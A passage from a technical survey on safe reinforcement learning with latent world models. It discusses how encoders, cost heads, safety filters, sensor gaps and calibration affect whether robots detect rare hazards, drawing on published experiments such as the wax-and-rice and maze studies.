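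One way to see what a latent state contains is to freeze the encoder and train a new decoder on its output. *Normalizing Flows are Capable World Models* (2026) does this for robot-manipulation images. For two of the world models it tests, LeWM and SMWM, the decoders recovered the broad layout of the scene but blurred parts of the robot and the objects, even when their depth was doubled to 24 layers. This shows that the details are hard to extract, but the latent state may still contain them. The new decoders were also trained on pixel error, which gives small objects little weight.

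A latent state trained on reconstruction sometimes keeps small objects. *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026) reports that its reconstructions of Atari games faithfully show the eggs in Alien, which are only small dots. This fits the arithmetic of the reconstruction loss, because the eggs are small but not rare, with many on screen at once in frame after frame.

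### Why the cost head may not rescue the hazard

The cost head's gradient also trains the latent state to retain the hazard, but if 1% of steps are unsafe, perfect cost prediction lowers the loss by at most 0.056 nats per step. With a Gaussian image likelihood of variance 1, the image loss is half the squared error, and reconstructing the hazard perfectly lowers it by another 0.06. Reducing the error in every colour value from 0.01 to 0.009 would lower the total loss by as much as both of these together.

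The cost head can also fail to get started. Take the simplest head, which computes $q = \sigma(w \cdot s + b)$ from the latent state $s$, where σ is the sigmoid and $w$ and $b$ are learned. The gradient that reaches the latent state is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial s} = (q - c)\,w.$$

If nothing in the latent state predicts the cost, training drives $w$ towards zero. The encoder then receives almost no gradient from the cost head, even when the head misses a violation. Random initial weights and noise usually keep $w$ from being exactly zero, so learning can still start if there are enough violations.

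The reward head has a similar weakness. *HarmonyDream* (Ma, Wu et al., 2023) measured the loss terms of DreamerV2, the predecessor of DreamerV3, and found the reward loss two orders of magnitude smaller than the observation loss. It then tried reward weights of 1, 10 and 100 on three robot tasks and found that adjusting the weight could make the agent learn much faster. When the task was to pull up a lever, the model with a weight of 1 falsely associated the robot's movements with the lever's and predicted the wrong reward. A weight of 100 corrected this.

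Their remedy adjusts the weights automatically to bring the loss terms closer to the same scale. For a term with average loss $\mathcal{L}$, it learns a scale σ (not the sigmoid) that minimises $\mathcal{L}/\sigma + \ln(1+\sigma)$, and weights the term by $1/\sigma$. A cost loss of 0.056 would get a weight of about 3.8, which, like $\beta_c$, would apply to both safe and unsafe steps.

### What happens without reconstruction

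Although reconstruction gives little weight to small hazards, Huang and colleagues found that SafeDreamer did worse without it on the navigation task that the running example simplifies. Reward rose more slowly and cost failed to fall. They suggest that more precise reconstruction may make the cost model more accurate. On a version of the task with more obstacles, they also varied the size of the random part of the latent state, $z_t$, and cost fell more when $z_t$ was larger.

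Neither experiment measures how many violations the cost head detects. Without reconstruction, the model may also predict the robot's movements less accurately, and a larger $z_t$ may improve those predictions. The results show that the agent needed a richer latent state to become safe, but not that the missing information was about the hazard.

These findings are compatible with the arithmetic for small hazards. Reconstruction gives the encoder 12,288 targets per image, whether or not a violation occurs, and every frame that shows the circle trains the encoder to represent its shape and position. If the circle covers 5% of the image and is in view in 30% of frames, it accounts for 1.5% of all pixels, almost 400 times the share of the small, rare hazard. Removing reconstruction then removes most of what the encoder learns about the circle. But the loss gives features weight according to how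 many pixels they affect and how often, regardless of how dangerous they are. A larger $z_t$ helps because it leaves room for features with less weight.

Ma and colleagues found the same pattern for reward. Their agent learned poorly when observation loss dominated the world model's training, and also when they removed that loss and trained the model on reward alone.

### Choosing which pixels to reconstruct

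Other researchers keep the reconstruction loss but change which pixels it covers. *TaskSense* (Islam and Huber, 2026) places a learned mask in front of the encoder, and the decoder reconstructs only the masked image. A penalty limits how much of the image the mask lets through, and a second loss prevents it from hiding everything by requiring the encoder's features to predict the robot's last action. The agent is competitive with DreamerV3 on standard control tasks and outperforms it when the images contain visual distractions.

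None of this guarantees that a hazard stays visible. The features that best predict the robot's last action may be its own moving parts, and under a fixed overhead camera a stationary hazard provides little information about that action. The mask also depends on the previous latent state instead of the current image, so it could hide a hazard that has just appeared.

*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) weights pixels by how much they affect the controller's action. This weighting suits the analysis of an existing controller but would be risky for training a new one, since a controller that ignores the hazard would give the hazard's pixels no weight. *Make the Pertinent Salient* (2024) reconstructs only the parts of the image that a mask marks as relevant, and warns that if the mask omits a relevant object, the encoder can learn to drop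 it. To address this, it switches off the reconstruction loss wherever a second predictor disagrees with the mask.

### When a safe and an unsafe state share a latent state

Safety labels record whether a step or action was unsafe, which makes them a more direct way to mark what matters. They address a problem that reconstruction quality alone does not capture. Wang and colleagues point out that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in something the agent needs to choose a safe action. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) likewise argues for judging a latent state by whether it discards the right information for the task, not by how much detail it keeps.

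Suppose the robot has the same position and speed in two scenes, but the circle is straight ahead in one and off to the side in the other. If the encoder gives both scenes the same latent state, any component that reads only the latent state and the action gives the same output in both scenes for the same action. Driving forward is then either allowed in both or forbidden in both, and a larger cost head or a better loss cannot change that.

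Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, turn this into a measurement. They study safety filters, which check each planned action and replace it with a backup action, such as braking, if it looks unsafe. Because two recorded images almost never have exactly the same latent state, the researchers group similar latent states and similar actions into cells. The *overlap* is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains an unsafe one. (A transition here is one action together with its outcome.)

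Suppose a data set contains 100 safe and 10 unsafe transitions. One cell has 60 of the safe ones, and another has the remaining 40 along with all 10 unsafe ones. The overlap is 40%. A filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts no unsafe transition must refuse the second cell but can accept the first, so the smallest share of safe transitions it can refuse is 40%. Mootz and colleagues prove that this minimum always equals the overlap. A filter that distinguishes between latent states within a cell can do better, unless those states are identical.

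### Three places for safety labels

The same study compares three ways of using safety labels:

- **A classifier on a frozen latent state.** The designer trains the world model without safety labels, freezes it, and then trains a classifier on its latent states. Nothing in the labels can change what the encoder keeps.
- **A label term in the world model's loss.** The labels help to train the encoder, as in SafeDreamer, but they compete with the other terms.
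- **A separate safety encoder.** A second encoder learns from the labels alone and reads the original image. It can recover a hazard that the world model's encoder dropped, though not one that the sensors never recorded, a problem that Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) examine in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*

The test environment is a U-shaped maze where a planner steers a ball to a goal. A block sits in a random place each episode. The encoders receive two consecutive 64 by 64 images along with the ball's position and velocity, but only the images show the block. An action counts as unsafe if the ball touches a wall or the block during the action or while braking afterwards. The data come from 3,000 episodes of random actions, and 16.8% of the transitions are unsafe.

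Mootz and colleagues train the same small classifier on each latent state, then use held-out unsafe actions to set its threshold so that it should accept about 2% of new unsafe actions. All three resulting filters come close to that rate, so their other results are comparable.

| Safety labels train | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Unsafe actions accepted, block only | Scene pairs separated | Goals reached |
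|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on frozen latent state | 96–97% | 30% | 15% | 0% | 39% |
| World model and classifier together | 94–96% | 32% | 12% | 10% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 16% | 3% | 86% | 72% |

The "block only" column covers actions that would have been safe without the block. Each scene pair has the same ball and action but the block in different places, so the action is unsafe in one scene and safe in the other. A filter separates a pair if it rejects the unsafe action and accepts the safe one.

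The scene pairs are the clearest evidence that the world model lost the hazard. The block was in the images, but moving it barely changed the latent state. The median latent distance between the two scenes of a pair was about 0.001% of the typical distance between different unsafe scenes. This rose to only 1.1% with the label term in the loss, compared with 88% for the separate encoder.

This failure barely shows in the overall rate of accepted unsafe actions. The filter on the frozen latent state missed 15% of block collisions but under 2% of all unsafe actions. Unsafe actions were common in the data, but these figures suggest that block collisions made up at most about an eighth of them, or roughly 2% of all transitions. With the label term, the model could therefore learn to predict most unsafe actions from the ball's position and velocity, without any information about the block.

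The difference also affected the planner. Without a filter, the ball reached 72% of reachable goals, but 37% of episodes ended in contact with a wall and 11% in contact with the block. The filter on the separate encoder reduced these to 6% and 1% without lowering the share of goals reached. The other two filters prevented slightly more wall contacts, but they stopped the ball so often that it reached no more than 39% of goals.

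How far these results apply to SafeDreamer is uncertain. The world model in the study learns to predict its own next latent state and has no reconstruction loss. An encoder can satisfy this objective while ignoring the block. Since the block is visible throughout an episode, reconstruction might well have preserved it. The safety encoder also has a different architecture and a latent state of 20 numbers instead of 192, so the labels are not the only difference between the designs. The results come from one environment, with a single training run for each of the two shared designs.

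The percentages also depend on the classifier and the number of cells. The same classifier refused 26% of safe actions when it received the true position of the block, more than with the separate encoder, so the classifier must be able to use the information it has. Doubling the number of cells for the latent state reduced the overlap to about 80% for the label-trained world model and 37% for the safety encoder, though the order stayed much the same.

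A shared latent state can work when the hazard doesn't move. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) trains a failure classifier together with a reconstruction-based world model in one task and on top of an already trained world model in another. Its simulated car has to avoid a circular obstacle that always sits at the centre and covers about a fifth of the floor. The latent state only needs to contain the car's position and heading, because the classifier can learn a fixed set of unsafe positions. In the maze, the block moves between episodes, so a position that is safe in one episode can be unsafe in the next.

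### Planning without a decoder

*Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025) introduces SPOWL, an agent whose world model has no decoder. The decoder is omitted to avoid *objective mismatch*, in which a world model's training objective, such as accurate images, differs from what the agent needs, which is high reward at low cost. SPOWL builds on TD-MPC2, an earlier agent that plans in a latent space without reconstructing observations.

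SPOWL learns its latent space by predicting the next latent state, the current reward and cost, and the future reward and cost. The loss for the next latent state compares the model's prediction with the encoding of the observation that followed. SPOWL plans only three steps ahead and uses its estimates of future reward and cost beyond that. It takes the planned action only if those estimates rate it at least as good and as safe as the action of a separately trained safe policy.

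Latyshev and colleagues compared the agents after 5 million steps. The table shows average reward and cost per episode for a simple robot on two navigation tasks.

| Agent | Reward, easier task | Cost, easier task | Reward, harder task | Cost, harder task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPOWL | 26.9 | 1.5 | 13.7 | 4.8 |
| SafeDreamer | 12.0 | 10.3 | 5.2 | 0 |
| TD-MPC2 (ignores cost) | 27.5 | 52.3 | 27.4 | 179.0 |

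On the easier task, SPOWL earns nearly as much reward as TD-MPC2 at a small fraction of the cost. On the harder task, SafeDreamer is safer but earns much less reward. The agents differ in their planners and cost limits as well as in whether they have a decoder, so this comparison cannot isolate the decoder's effect. In a separate experiment that comes closer to isolating it, the researchers added a decoder to SPOWL purely as an extra loss. Cost did not improve, and reward fell considerably.

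This seems to contradict Huang and colleagues, who found that cost failed to fall without reconstruction, but the two experiments differ in their inputs and training signals. SPOWL receives lists of numbers instead of images, including simulated lidar readings of nearby objects, so its encoder doesn't have to find a small hazard among thousands of pixels. SPOWL also has other training signals to replace reconstruction. In SafeDreamer, estimates of future reward and cost do not train the encoder, so removing reconstruction leaves only the reward, the current cost and the terms that make latent states predictable to train it.

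It is less clear what would preserve the hazard in SPOWL's latent space when costs are nearly always zero. On the easier task, only 1.3% of its training steps were unsafe. Predicting the next latent state does not require the encoder to keep the hazard, since a constant latent state would be easiest to predict. Reward is much denser because the robot earns some for every step towards the goal. But predicting reward mainly requires the positions of the robot and the goal. Latyshev and colleagues report that the imbalance between safe and unsafe transitions slowed the learning of cost on this task, and that cost predictions over the three planned steps were too optimistic early in training.

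Predicting future cost spreads the signal over more steps, because the future cost is already above zero while the robot approaches the circle. The encoder can therefore reduce the prediction loss by representing the circle before the robot reaches it. However, as the policy learns to avoid the circle, the expected future cost falls towards zero almost everywhere. SPOWL's estimates take the next action as an input, so a recorded action that drives into the circle can still have a positive target under a safe policy. That signal lasts only as long as the replay buffer contains such actions.

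## Hazards that the sensors do not show

Suppose the hazard circle is a hot patch of floor that looks identical to the rest. If the patch never moves, the cost head can still learn its position from the recorded costs. But if the patch moves between episodes, two identical images can have different costs, and no encoder can tell them apart. A separate safety encoder, like the one that tracked the block in Mootz and colleagues' maze, would not help.

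### Estimation gaps and prediction gaps

Kim and colleagues describe two ways in which limited sensors can hide a hazard. In an estimation gap, the observation does not show whether a violation is happening now. For example, an ordinary camera does not show whether a pan is overheating, because it does not measure temperature. In a prediction gap, the violation is visible once it happens, but the model cannot predict it from the available observations. For example, a camera above an opaque bottle shows a spill immediately, but not whether the bottle was full beforehand.

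An estimation gap affects the cost head even on real observations. With a prediction gap, the cost head can be almost perfect on real observations and still fail on imagined rollouts. Both differ from cases where compression discards a visible hazard, which a designer can fix with a better loss or encoder without changing the sensors.

### The wax and rice experiments

Kim and colleagues created an estimation gap by having a robot arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate. The wax had to stay below 72 °C. They trained their world model, a recurrent state-space model, on 180 trajectories in which a human operator raised and lowered the pan. An infrared camera supplied the safety labels. One version received only ordinary camera images, and another also received infrared images.

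The researchers then trained a safety filter inside each model. By default, the arm left the pan on the hotplate, so the filter had to make it lift the pan in time. The filter with infrared lifted the pan in all 20 trials. The camera-only filter failed in 85% of trials.

To test the prediction gap, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice, and more than five spilled grains counted as a violation. The training data were 650 trajectories, half of them with an empty bottle. One model received only camera images, and the other also received readings from a touch sensor on the arm's finger. In 50 trials with a full bottle, a policy that had learned to spill proposed actions in chunks of 16 steps, about one second of movement. The camera-only model assigned a failure probability below 0.2 to more than half of the chunks that caused a spill, while the model with touch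 did so for only one chunk.

Some of this optimism is unavoidable. If half of all bottles are empty, a calibrated camera-only model should predict a 0.5 probability of a spill for a movement that would certainly spill rice from a full bottle. Missing information about whether the bottle is full does not fully explain predictions below 0.2, though uncertainty about whether the tilt was steep enough could also have lowered them.

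### How much one image reveals

To measure an estimation gap, Kim and colleagues estimate the mutual information between an observation $X$ and the safety label $Y$. This is the amount by which seeing the observation reduces uncertainty about the label:

$$I(Y;X) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X).$$

The entropy $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty before seeing the image. If 10% of images are unsafe, it is −0.1 ln 0.1 − 0.9 ln 0.9 ≈ 0.325 nats. The conditional entropy $H(Y \mid X)$ is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. Nobody can calculate it directly, because the true probability of a violation given an image is unknown. The researchers therefore train a predictor $Q$ and use its cross-entropy instead:

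$$I(Y;X) \ge H(Y) - H(P,Q), \qquad H(P,Q) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\ln Q(Y \mid X)\big].$$

The cross-entropy exceeds the conditional entropy by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and those of $Q$. Since this divergence is never negative, the right-hand side is a lower bound, and a better predictor makes it tighter. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the world model's encoder on images from trajectories that it has not seen in training.
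2. Use 80% of those trajectories to train a linear probe, a classifier that predicts the label from a weighted sum of the encoder's outputs.
3. Use another 10% to adjust the probe's confidence.
4. Measure the probe's cross-entropy on the last 10%, subtract it from $H(Y)$, and divide the result by $H(Y)$.

A result of 0 means that the probe does no better than always predicting the base rate, and 1 means perfect prediction.

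| Task and sensor | Normalised information | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wax, camera | 0.221 | 0.870 | 0.626 |
| Wax, infrared | 0.801 | 0.969 | 0.983 |
| Wax, both | 0.853 | 0.979 | 0.988 |
| Rice, camera | 0.962 | 0.994 | 0.988 |
| Rice, touch | 0.221 | 0.838 | 0.687 |
| Rice, both | 0.968 | 0.995 | 0.988 |

Accuracy overstates how well the camera detects unsafe images in the wax task. The camera probe's accuracy is 0.870, only ten points below infrared, but about 10% of the samples in a related test on the same task were unsafe. If the share was similar here, a probe that always answered "safe" would have an accuracy of 0.90. Balanced accuracy gives safe and unsafe images equal weight. Together, the camera's two accuracy figures imply that its probe detects only about a third of unsafe images. Normalised information also takes the probe's confidence into account,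 and it shows the largest difference between the two sensors.

A low value may mean that the image lacks the information, that the encoder dropped it, as happened with the block in the maze, or that a linear probe is too simple to extract it. Training a larger classifier directly on the images would help distinguish these cases.

The measure also does not capture prediction gaps. For rice, the camera scores 0.962 because it shows a spill as soon as one happens. Touch scores only 0.221, yet adding it made the model much better at anticipating spills.

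### Predicting the outcome sixteen steps ahead

Kim and colleagues test prediction differently. They give the world model three steps of recorded history, let it predict 16 steps from the recorded actions alone, and compare the predicted safety outcomes with the real ones. The table shows each result as a share of all samples.

| Model | Safe, predicted safe | Violation missed | False alarm | Violation predicted | Recall |
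|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wax, camera | 75.1% | 1.8% | 14.9% | 8.3% | 82% |
| Wax, camera and infrared | 89.6% | 2.0% | 0.4% | 8.0% | 80% |
| Rice, camera | 75.0% | 1.5% | 0.3% | 23.2% | 94% |
| Rice, camera and touch | 75.2% | 1.4% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 94% |

The camera-only wax model misses no more violations than the model with infrared, and its errors are mostly false alarms. The researchers summarise each model with an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, but they count "safe" as the positive class. This makes the camera-only model look fairly accurate, with a score of 0.899 compared with 0.986 for the model with infrared. If violations are the positive class, the scores are 0.50 and 0.87.

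The false alarms help explain why the arm left the pan on the hotplate. In one held-out example, the arm lifts the pan and the camera-only model still predicts overheating. If the model predicts the same danger whether or not the arm lifts the pan, training a policy inside the model does not favor lifting it. In the robot trials, the camera-only filter intervened, on average before the wax reached the limit, but its backup action usually left the pan where it was. An estimation gap can therefore make an agent unsafe even when the model misses few violations.

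For rice, the table barely shows the prediction gap that was clear on the robot. When the two models disagree, the one with touch is right about 75% of the time, but the false-alarm rates imply that they disagree on only about 1% of samples. Many of the recorded sequences may be easy, either because rice is already visible or because the bottle never tilts far enough to spill. The robot trials covered only full bottles and the actions that caused the spill. A test for a prediction gap should focus on sequences that start before any violation is visible.

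### Extra sensors during training only

A sensor that is too expensive or fragile for everyday use can still help train the model. *Privileged Sensing Scaffolds Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studied this approach on ten tasks, with extra cameras, touch sensors or exact object positions available only during training.

Kim and colleagues trained a third wax model that received only ordinary camera images but had to reconstruct the infrared images too. After training, it needed no infrared camera. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials.

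The extra training did not make the camera images more informative. The normalised information was 0.15, slightly below the original camera-only model's 0.221. But the F1 score for predictions 16 steps ahead rose from 0.899 to 0.943. The model seems to have learned that lifting the pan reduces the danger, even though it could not measure the temperature. Kim and colleagues say they cannot tell whether a better latent state or better predictions of movement produced the improvement.

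The new filter, which had infrared only in training, was also more cautious. It intervened at an average image intensity of 0.522, while the filter with an infrared camera intervened at 0.695, just below the limit of 0.75. The new filter's interventions also varied much more between trials. If intensity rises linearly from 57 °C to 77 °C, which fits the stated limit, these averages are about 67 °C and 71 °C. Intervening early was harmless here because lifting the pan was always safe, but it might prevent a robot from finishing a task that required melting the wax.

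The evidence from navigation tasks is mixed. *PIGDreamer* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains one world model on camera images and another on information from the simulator, such as the true state. It pushes the camera model's latent states towards representations that also contain the simulator's information, and gives that information to the cost head and critics. Only the camera model and the policy remain after training. The agent achieved higher rewards than SafeDreamer at near-zero cost, but training took 28% longer.

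Most of the benefit disappeared when the researchers stopped aligning the latent states. An agent that only reconstructed the extra information, much as the wax model did, did slightly better than SafeDreamer on one set of tasks and worse on another. The researchers suggest that such agents cannot compensate once that information is gone. Infrared may have helped with the wax because the useful lesson, that lifting the pan cools it, applies whatever the exact temperature.

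Huang, Wang and colleagues also present a theorem and conclude from it that agents without privileged information underestimate future costs. The theorem compares the highest value achievable with full knowledge of the state to the highest achievable from partial observations, and they apply it to cost in the same way as to reward. But an agent does not try to maximise cost, so the theorem has little bearing on cost estimates for the policy the agent follows.

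### Calibrating the failure threshold

For the rice task, Kim and colleagues did not change the world model, but changed the failure probability at which the filter intervenes. They chose this threshold by conformal calibration, which uses recorded violations to limit how often the filter accepts a new violation.

They recorded 50 spills and noted the highest failure probability that the model had predicted for the actions behind each one. They wanted to accept at most 12% of spill-causing actions, so the threshold is the sixth-lowest of these probabilities (0.12 × 51, rounded down, is 6). If a new spill comes from the same distribution, it is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking. The chance that its predicted probability falls below the threshold is therefore at most 6/51, or 11.8%.

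Calibration set the threshold at 0.02 for the camera-only model and 0.24 for the model with touch. In new trials, both filters let 14% of full bottles spill, close to the target. With empty bottles, the filter with touch allowed 60% of pours and the camera-only filter allowed 18%. The camera-only filter treated full and empty bottles almost alike, so calibration made it safer by making it refuse most pours.

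Stricter targets make the filter refuse more safe actions. Using the latent state that no longer encoded the block in the maze, Mootz and colleagues found that the filter refused 4% of safe actions when it was allowed to accept 20% of unsafe ones, and 67% when it was allowed to accept only 0.2%.

Calibration also needs examples of violations, which may be rare. For a limit of $\delta$, the method needs at least $1/\delta - 1$ independent examples, which means 8 for a limit of 12%, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%. Collecting 999 examples is tedious for rice spills and may be impossible for serious collisions. The guarantee assumes that new violations resemble the recorded ones, so a planner that tries different actions can make it fail.

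Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, propose a filter that becomes more or less conservative during use. At each step, it measures the distance between the latent state that the model predicted and the one that the encoder infers from the new image. When recent distances are large, it covers a wider range of latent states around the next prediction and evaluates the action by the most dangerous of them. In one simulation, a car drove onto a slippery patch where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The prediction error rose, and the filter steered the car away from an obstacle.

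This works because the camera images showed that the car had moved too far. It would probably not help with the opaque bottle, since a full bottle and an empty one look the same until the rice falls out.

### Can memory close the gaps?

Earlier images may contain evidence of a hazard that the current image does not show. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* describes an agent's memory as an approximation to a belief, the probability of each possible state given everything the agent has observed. A perfect memory would make this belief exact, but it could not add information that no observation contained. The recurrent state can retain the information that someone filled the bottle until the pour, if the camera saw it happen. But if the camera has only seen a closed bottle, and half of all bottles are full, the estimated probability that this one is full stays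 at 50% however long the memory is.

Wind is hidden from a drone's sensors, but it can be inferred because it pushes the drone off course. *Same World, Different Knowledge* (Min, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a network to estimate the wind from the last 12 steps (0.6 seconds) of a simulated quadrotor's movements and commands, then passed the estimate to a model that predicted the quadrotor's motion. In strong wind, the quadrotor reached its goal without a collision in 67 of 100 scenes with obstacles, compared with 65 when the model received the true wind and 39 when the wind input was zero.

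A history helps only if training teaches the model to use it. Min and colleagues also trained a motion model on flights in wind, with the same 12 steps of history but no wind input, and it succeeded in only 44 scenes. The successful network was trained to predict the simulator's true wind, so its training too depended on privileged information. Errors in its other inputs also made its estimates less accurate. When the values it received for the quadrotor's mass and thrust were 10% off, success fell from 67 scenes to 49.

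Heat is a harder case. Kim and colleagues simulate a vehicle on a floor with a circular hot region, a setup similar to the robot and its circle. The vehicle heats up at a constant rate inside the region and cools down twice as fast outside it. Its heat must stay below a limit, but the camera shows damage from overheating only after the vehicle has left the region. The camera-only filter learned to stop the vehicle inside the region, where no image shows a failure. The filter with infrared drove the vehicle out before it overheated.

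In principle, an agent that remembers when it entered the region can calculate how much the vehicle has heated up since then. But the training trajectories start with random amounts of heat, and no earlier camera image shows the starting value, so memory can improve the agent's estimate of the heat but not always make it exact.

The results fit this partial answer. A linear probe on a single camera image has a balanced accuracy of 0.74. The safety classifier, which uses the latent state after five steps of history, detects 95% of violations and raises false alarms on 14% of safe states, a balanced accuracy of about 0.91. Memory may not explain all of the improvement, because the classifier is also more flexible than the probe and its training shaped the latent state. Even so, the filter built on this latent state kept the vehicle in the hot region.

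The camera-only wax model also had a recurrent state, so memory did not prevent its failures. But its filter was trained on imagined rollouts that began after only five recorded steps, less than two seconds of heating. The experiment does not show whether a longer history would have helped.

As Wang and colleagues note, a stored belief can also become outdated when the world changes and no new observation corrects it. If someone turns up the hotplate out of the camera's view, a model that estimates temperature from elapsed time will keep using the old heating rate and underestimate the temperature until the wax visibly melts.

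## Cost functions that are given and cost functions that are learned

Kim and colleagues could label their wax images because an infrared camera measured the temperature. Some designers instead know the exact rule that defines a violation, and others have only a sentence describing one. The source of the cost determines what the agent still has to learn and who has to commit the violations it learns from.

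| Source of the cost | What the agent must learn | What can go wrong | Who supplies the violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A known formula applied to predicted states | How the world moves, and how to recover the formula's inputs from the latent state | Wrong inputs give a wrong cost | Nobody has to, but the world model needs data from near the hazard |
| A cost recorded at every step, with no known formula | A cost head | The head misses violations that are rare or missing from the latent state | The agent, or whoever recorded the data |
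| Labels from people or instruments | A failure classifier | Labels are late, wrong or limited to visible failures | Often people who stage failures on purpose |
| An image or a sentence | A measure of how well a situation matches the constraint | The measure responds to the wrong feature | Old data with similar situations, or the agent during training |

### A known circle and an uncertain position

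Suppose the designer knows that the hazard is a circle with a radius of 1 metre around a point $m$. The cost of a position $x$ is then

$$c(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \|x - m\| < 1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

This formula is always right when it is given the robot's true position. It needs no training, so it does not matter how rare violations are. During planning, however, it is given a predicted position. Suppose the prediction error towards or away from the edge follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 cm. If the robot will actually be 5 cm inside the circle, the formula scores it as safe 31% of the time. This falls to 2.3% at 20 cm inside and to less than one in a million at 50 cm.

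The same position error makes the formula miss a larger share of a small hazard than of a large one. If the model always places the robot 10 cm too far from the centre of a circular hazard, the formula misses every position in the outer 10 cm of the circle. That ring makes up 19% of the area of a circle with a radius of 1 metre, but 75% of one with a radius of 20 cm.

A latent world model adds another source of error, because it predicts a latent state and needs a decoder to convert it into a position. A 10 cm decoder error is as harmful as a 10 cm dynamics error, even if the latent state is exactly right. The formula also requires the circle's position. If the circle moves between episodes and the latent state no longer encodes its position, the decoder's estimate of $m$ can only be a guess.

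These errors are easier to compensate for when the cost formula is known. If the model predicts a range of positions centred 5 cm outside the circle, with the same 10 cm spread, applying the formula to the average position gives a cost of 0. Averaging the formula's output over many sampled positions gives 0.31, which is the actual risk. The designer can also enlarge the circle's radius by 20 cm, so that the formula misses a robot at the true edge only 2.3% of the time. The enlarged circle covers 44% more floor than the original, or four times as much floor as the original if the original radius was 20 cm.

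### SafeDreamer's two ways of computing cost

Huang and colleagues use a different source of cost for each type of input. When the observation is a short list of numbers, SafeDreamer reconstructs it from the latent state and computes the cost from the reconstruction, without using the cost head directly. The cost limit for these tasks is 0. When the observation is an image, SafeDreamer uses the learned cost head and its usual limit of 2.

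A limit of 0 is workable with an indicator formula because a plan whose reconstructed observations are all safe has a predicted cost of exactly 0. However, a plan that passes 5 cm from the circle gets the same score as one that passes 5 metres away, although a small prediction error could make the closer plan unsafe. A calibrated cost head would give the closer plan a higher cost.

The two methods are never tested on the same task, so the results do not show how much using the learned cost head reduces safety. Lists of numbers are also easier to encode than images. A fairer test would compare the cost head with the reconstruction method on the low-dimensional tasks.

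Designers rarely have a formula for computing a cost from pixels, so an agent that works from images has to learn one from recorded costs. *FOSP* (Cao, Xin and colleagues, 2024) adds a cost decoder to DreamerV3, trains it on the costs in a fixed data set, and only then lets the agent practise in its environment. The agent's first examples of violations therefore come from recordings. But according to the paper, future costs are difficult to estimate from a fixed data set, which makes a policy trained under an average-cost limit more likely to violate it.

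### A safety guarantee that assumes the cost is known

Some methods raise predicted costs wherever the world model is uncertain. Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a large enough increase makes a policy safe in the real environment if it is safe in the model. Their method is called CAP, and the proof rests on the inequality

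$$\sum_{s,a} \rho_T(s,a)\, c(s,a) \;\le\; \sum_{s,a} \rho_{\hat T}(s,a)\,\big(c(s,a) + \gamma\beta\, u(s,a)\big).$$

Here $\rho_T$ is how often the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$ in the real environment, with later steps discounted, and $\rho_{\hat T}$ is the same frequency in the learned model. The penalty $u$ is at least as large as the model's error about the next state, and β reflects how large future costs can become. Because the same cost function $c$ appears on both sides, the inequality accounts for errors in predicting which states the policy reaches, but assumes that the agent knows the cost of each state and action.

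Even with this assumption, the penalty is too large to use directly. Ma and colleagues test CAP in grid worlds with 64 cells and four actions. For a 95% guarantee, their formula gives $u \approx 0.89$ after 100 visits to each combination of cell and action. With their discount of 0.99, $\gamma\beta$ can reach 99, so the penalty could reach 88, although the cost is never above 1. They replace it with a smaller penalty, $\kappa/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of visits. The factor $\kappa$ rises when the cost of real episodes exceeds the limit and falls when it does not. With this penalty, no policy exceeded the limit during training across 100 random grid worlds. Without a penalty, an average of 10 out of 30 did.

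For larger tasks, Ma and colleagues train a neural network to predict the cost, so the proof no longer applies. It would need another term for how much the network understates the cost of the states that the policy visits in the model. If costs are 0 or 1, CAP adds its uncertainty estimate to the network's raw output before deciding whether a step is unsafe, which can change a narrowly "safe" classification to "unsafe". But in the image-based version, the uncertainty estimate measures how much several models disagree about the next latent state. If they agree on where a car will go and the cost network wrongly scores that state as safe, the estimate stays small and the violation goes undetected.

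Adjusting κ corrects the total cost because the adjustment uses costs from real episodes. However, it raises the penalty where the dynamics are uncertain, not where the cost network is wrong. In an image-based racing task where every skid counted as a violation, the average cost at the end of training was 0.4 with CAP and 9.3 without a penalty. The car still skidded in 93 of about 200 training episodes, and the experiment does not show how many of those skids the cost network missed.

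### Failures that people label

There is no convenient formula for whether a robot arm is about to spill a bag of sweets. Nakamura and colleagues point out that designers usually describe failure by a signed distance, which is positive outside the forbidden region and negative inside. This suits collisions but not spills. Their latent safety filter replaces the distance with a classifier $\ell$ that reads the latent state $z$ and learns from labelled images. Its loss is

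$$\frac{1}{N_{\text{safe}}}\sum_{\text{safe}} \mathrm{ReLU}(\delta - \ell(z)) + \frac{1}{N_{\text{fail}}}\sum_{\text{fail}} \mathrm{ReLU}(\delta + \ell(z)),$$

where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The loss disappears once every safe image scores at least $\delta$ and every failure scores at most $-\delta$. Beyond those values nothing pushes the score further, so it indicates which side of the boundary a state is on but not how far away the boundary is.

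The loss averages over safe images and failures separately, which has the same effect as a class weight that balances the two groups. The extra false alarms do less harm here than in a planner that compares total cost with a limit, because the filter never sums costs.

From the classifier, the researchers compute a safety value for each latent state:

$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\; \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[V(z')\big]\Big\},$$

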